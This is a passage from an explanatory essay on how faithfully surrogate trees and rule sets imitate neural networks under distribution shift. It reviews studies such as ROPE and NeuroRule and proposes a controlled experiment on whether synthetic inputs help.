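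Both views are right about the labels, but they differ over which inputs the network will have to handle. Drawing features independently does not distinguish between impossible cases, such as a retired child, and cases a hospital may well see, such as conflicting records from different departments. For a small tree, it seems better to draw inputs that represent the changes a user expects.

### Fidelity measured after a shift

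Lakkaraju and colleagues built a method around this idea. Their framework, ROPE, looks for the surrogate E that stays closest to the model B when the inputs move in the least favourable way:

$$\min_E \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \ell\big(E(x+\delta),\, B(x+\delta)\big)\right]$$

Here ℓ measures disagreement, and Δ is the set of allowed changes, which limits how far each feature can move and how far all features can move in total. ROPE also labels synthetic inputs, but it starts from real ones and concentrates on the changes that cause the most disagreement. For rule sets, it draws several changes at random and counts a rule as wrong about an input if the model gives any of the changed copies a different class.

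The experiments used three datasets, each with two real populations: 31,000 defendants on bail in two US states, 19,000 students in two school districts, and 22,000 patients in two Californian counties. Each method built its explanation from one population, and Lakkaraju and colleagues then measured fidelity on that population and on the other. They compared ROPE with three existing methods. LIME and SHAP fit linear models near individual inputs, and the experiment combined several of these into one explanation. MUSE fits a set of rules to the training data. The model to be explained was a five-layer network:

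| Method | Bail: original, shifted | School: original, shifted | Health: original, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 79%, 64% | 68%, 57% | 81%, 69% |
| SHAP | 76%, 66% | 67%, 59% | 83%, 68% |
| MUSE | 75%, 59% | 66%, 51% | 79%, 61% |
| ROPE, one rule set | 64%, 61% | 65%, 63% | 73%, 69% |
| ROPE, one rule set per cluster of inputs | 82%, 77% | 73%, 71% | 84%, 78% |

MUSE's fidelity fell by 15 to 18 percentage points, which is 21% to 23% of its original value. LIME and SHAP lost 12% to 19% of theirs, and every version of ROPE lost at most about 7%. When the model was a forest, boosted trees or a support vector machine, MUSE lost between 14% and 25% and ROPE lost less than 5%.

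Lakkaraju and colleagues suggest that MUSE did worst because it relies entirely on the training data, while LIME and SHAP also use altered inputs. That would support using synthetic inputs, but LIME and SHAP also fit a different kind of model from MUSE, and ROPE differs from MUSE in both its objective and the structure of its rules. The paper doesn't report results for a version of ROPE with all the changes set to zero, which would have isolated the effect of the altered inputs. The "original" scores also come from the data used to build the explanations, so part of each drop may be ordinary overfitting, though probably a small part, given thousands of examples and short explanations.

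Lakkaraju and colleagues also tested two of the kinds of shift separately. They generated 5,000 examples with two to ten normally distributed features, trained a network on random labels, and then changed either the correlations or the means. A change in correlation mostly produces new combinations of feature values, and a large change in means produces values outside the training range. When the correlations changed, LIME and SHAP lost nearly as much fidelity as MUSE, but when the means changed, their losses were closer to ROPE's. This may be because their altered inputs stay near real ones, so they cover small changes in value better than extensive recombination. The description of the experiment must be incomplete, because as described, one correlation between −1 and 1 is drawn for all pairs of features, and ten features cannot all have correlations below −1/9 with one another.

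ROPE was also better at identifying the rules a model uses. Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a readable rule set on defendants from one state, treated it as the unknown model, and explained it using defendants from the other state. ROPE's single rule set recovered an average of 6.23 of the model's rules, compared with 4.39 for MUSE's.

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, found a similar loss of faithfulness in simplified copies of transformers, the networks behind language models. They trained small transformers to match nested brackets, then compressed part of each network's internal representation to a few dimensions chosen using training examples. With four dimensions, a copy made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect,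 but the copy's predictions differed considerably from it. A simplification that did not depend on any data stayed faithful on every test except deeper nesting. This suggests that the inputs used to build a surrogate can limit where it is faithful, but the experiment involved neither trees nor synthetic inputs.

Other studies varied the synthetic inputs but tested only on data like the training data. *RuleMatrix* (2018) extracted rule lists from a network with four hidden layers, and varied the number of sampled inputs from a quarter of the number of training examples to eight times that number. Test-set fidelity generally rose with the number of samples on all three datasets. Craven's lift-control tree kept its fidelity under new traffic, but he didn't grow a tree without synthetic inputs for comparison.

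### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has paid more attention to shifts but still has not isolated the effect of synthetic inputs. Eshbaugh's linear surrogate for house prices used no synthetic inputs. On the highest incomes its fidelity held up, but the network's error rose from 0.519 to 0.927, and the surrogate became more accurate than the network it imitated. Fidelity can therefore persist under a shift that makes the network unreliable, and a user who sees only the fidelity score would have no warning.

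*ShapShift* (2026) uses surrogate trees to explain why a model's average prediction differs between two datasets. A tree can account for such a change only if the share of inputs reaching each leaf changes. Suppose that half the patients reach one leaf, and that the network's average prediction for them rises by 0.10 because they are older than before. The tree would miss 0.05 of the overall change. For one network in the paper, whose average prediction rose by 0.083, that would be more than half the rise. *ShapShift* therefore changes how the tree chooses its tests and keeps the same source of inputs.

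In control tasks such as Craven's lifts, a surrogate that takes over from the original controller can itself shift the data. In *ORCAID*, Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026) address this in two ways. First, they group the situations that the original controller visits, add random noise to the centre of each group and record the controller's action at the resulting points. On features scaled from 0 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.15, about two and a half times TREPAN's kernel width for 273 examples. Second, they let the surrogate take control, collect the situations in which its actions differ significantly from the controller's, and retrain it on the controller's actions. Across nine tasks, the resulting rules generally imitated the controller more closely than ordinary trees did. All the surrogates in that comparison used the same sampling settings, so the advantage reflects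 the type of model, not the source of the inputs.

The closest approach to the missing comparison comes from Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026), in *NeuroRule*. They trained networks on the middle 80%, 90% or 95% of three medical datasets and kept the examples with extreme values as shifted data. An evolutionary algorithm then bred sets of rules to imitate each network. In one experiment it used real inputs labelled by the network, and in another the same number of synthetic inputs, drawn uniformly between each feature's lowest and highest values. The table gives accuracy, averaged here over the three ways of dividing the data:

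| Dataset | Test data | Network | Rules from real inputs | Rules from synthetic inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | Middle | 96.8% | 92.8% | 87.8% |
| Breast cancer | Extremes | 87.8% | 92.7% | 88.7% |
| Heart disease | Middle | 89.0% | 88.7% | 83.9% |
| Heart disease | Extremes | 74.7% | 84.3% | 82.1% |
| Diabetes | Middle | 73.4% | 71.8% | 70.2% |
| Diabetes | Extremes | 70.2% | 70.5% | 69.9% |

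Replacing real inputs with synthetic ones lowered accuracy by 3.8 points on the middle of the data and by 2.3 points on the extremes. Kodavanti and colleagues suggest that the networks' boundaries are inaccurate where training data are sparse, and that the rules reproduce them.

But accuracy is a poor guide to fidelity when the network itself is often wrong. On the extremes of the heart data, the rules from real inputs were nearly 10 points more accurate than the network, so they must have disagreed with it on nearly 10% of patients or more. The rules from synthetic inputs must have disagreed with it on at least about 7%. The synthetic inputs may have lowered accuracy on the extremes while raising fidelity there, as the view that favours off-support labels implies, but the published figures are not enough to tell.

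The rule sets grown from real and synthetic inputs may also have differed in size. Without a penalty on length, those grown from real inputs had between 39 and 197 conditions on average, but Kodavanti and colleagues give no such count for the synthetic version. It is also unclear whether the feature ranges used for sampling included the extremes, in which case the synthetic inputs covered values that the real training inputs did not. Finally, a poor result for uniform sampling is only weak evidence about how well sampling from marginal distributions or joint models would work.

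No known study measures the fidelity of surrogate trees on shifted data with and without synthetic inputs while holding everything else fixed.

### The missing experiment

Such a study would be straightforward. It would use the same network, tree-growing algorithm, number of tests and candidate thresholds throughout, and change only the inputs:

| Inputs used to grow the tree | Reason to include them |
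|---|---|
| Training inputs, relabelled by the network | Baseline for all the others |
| The same, plus draws from marginal distributions | TREPAN's own method |
| The same, plus uniform draws | Widest coverage within the training range |
| The same, plus draws from MUNGE or a Gaussian mixture | New inputs that keep most links between features |
| The same, plus fresh real inputs from the original population | Separates the benefit of more inputs from that of unusual ones |
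| The same, plus real inputs from the new population | Shows how much a tree of this size could gain |

Every version with extra inputs should have the same number at each node. The mixture would come from Bastani and colleagues, whose sampler can supply that number however deep the node is. The quantity of interest is the gain over the baseline on a distribution D:

$$G_D = F_D(\text{with extra inputs}) - F_D(\text{training inputs only})$$

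In the example with the three departments, G is −50 points on held-out data and +25 points once the records are independent. If off-support labels are only noise, G should be zero or negative on both kinds of data. If they help a tree imitate the network, G should be positive on shifted data, at least when the shift produces new combinations. The trade-off between fidelity on held-out data and fidelity on shifted data should also weaken as the trees grow, so the experiment should cover several sizes, such as 7, 15 and 31 tests.

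The shifted data should be real. Two populations, like the two states in the bail data, provide a natural shift but mix all three kinds of shift. To separate them, a researcher could change the proportions of age groups in the test data, withhold every patient with a certain combination of individually familiar values, or withhold the patients in the highest tenth of one feature. The withheld patients must stay out of both the network's and the tree's training data. The researcher must also choose settings such as the kernel width without looking at the shifted data.

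Two networks that agree on every real input can give opposite answers on inputs outside the real data distribution, so testing one network is not enough. Repeating the experiment with ten networks, each trained from different random starting weights, would show whether a gain is typical or due to chance in one training run.

The test inputs don't need diagnoses, because fidelity measures agreement with the network. With two classes, the comparison depends only on the inputs where the two trees differ, since the network agrees with exactly one of them there. If the trees differ on 10% of inputs, about 2,000 test inputs give an 80% chance of detecting a two-percentage-point difference in fidelity at the 5% level. Each of the three datasets that Lakkaraju and colleagues used has thousands more inputs than that. The results should also include the fidelity of a tree with a single leaf, the baseline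 that Craven's lift experiment lacked.
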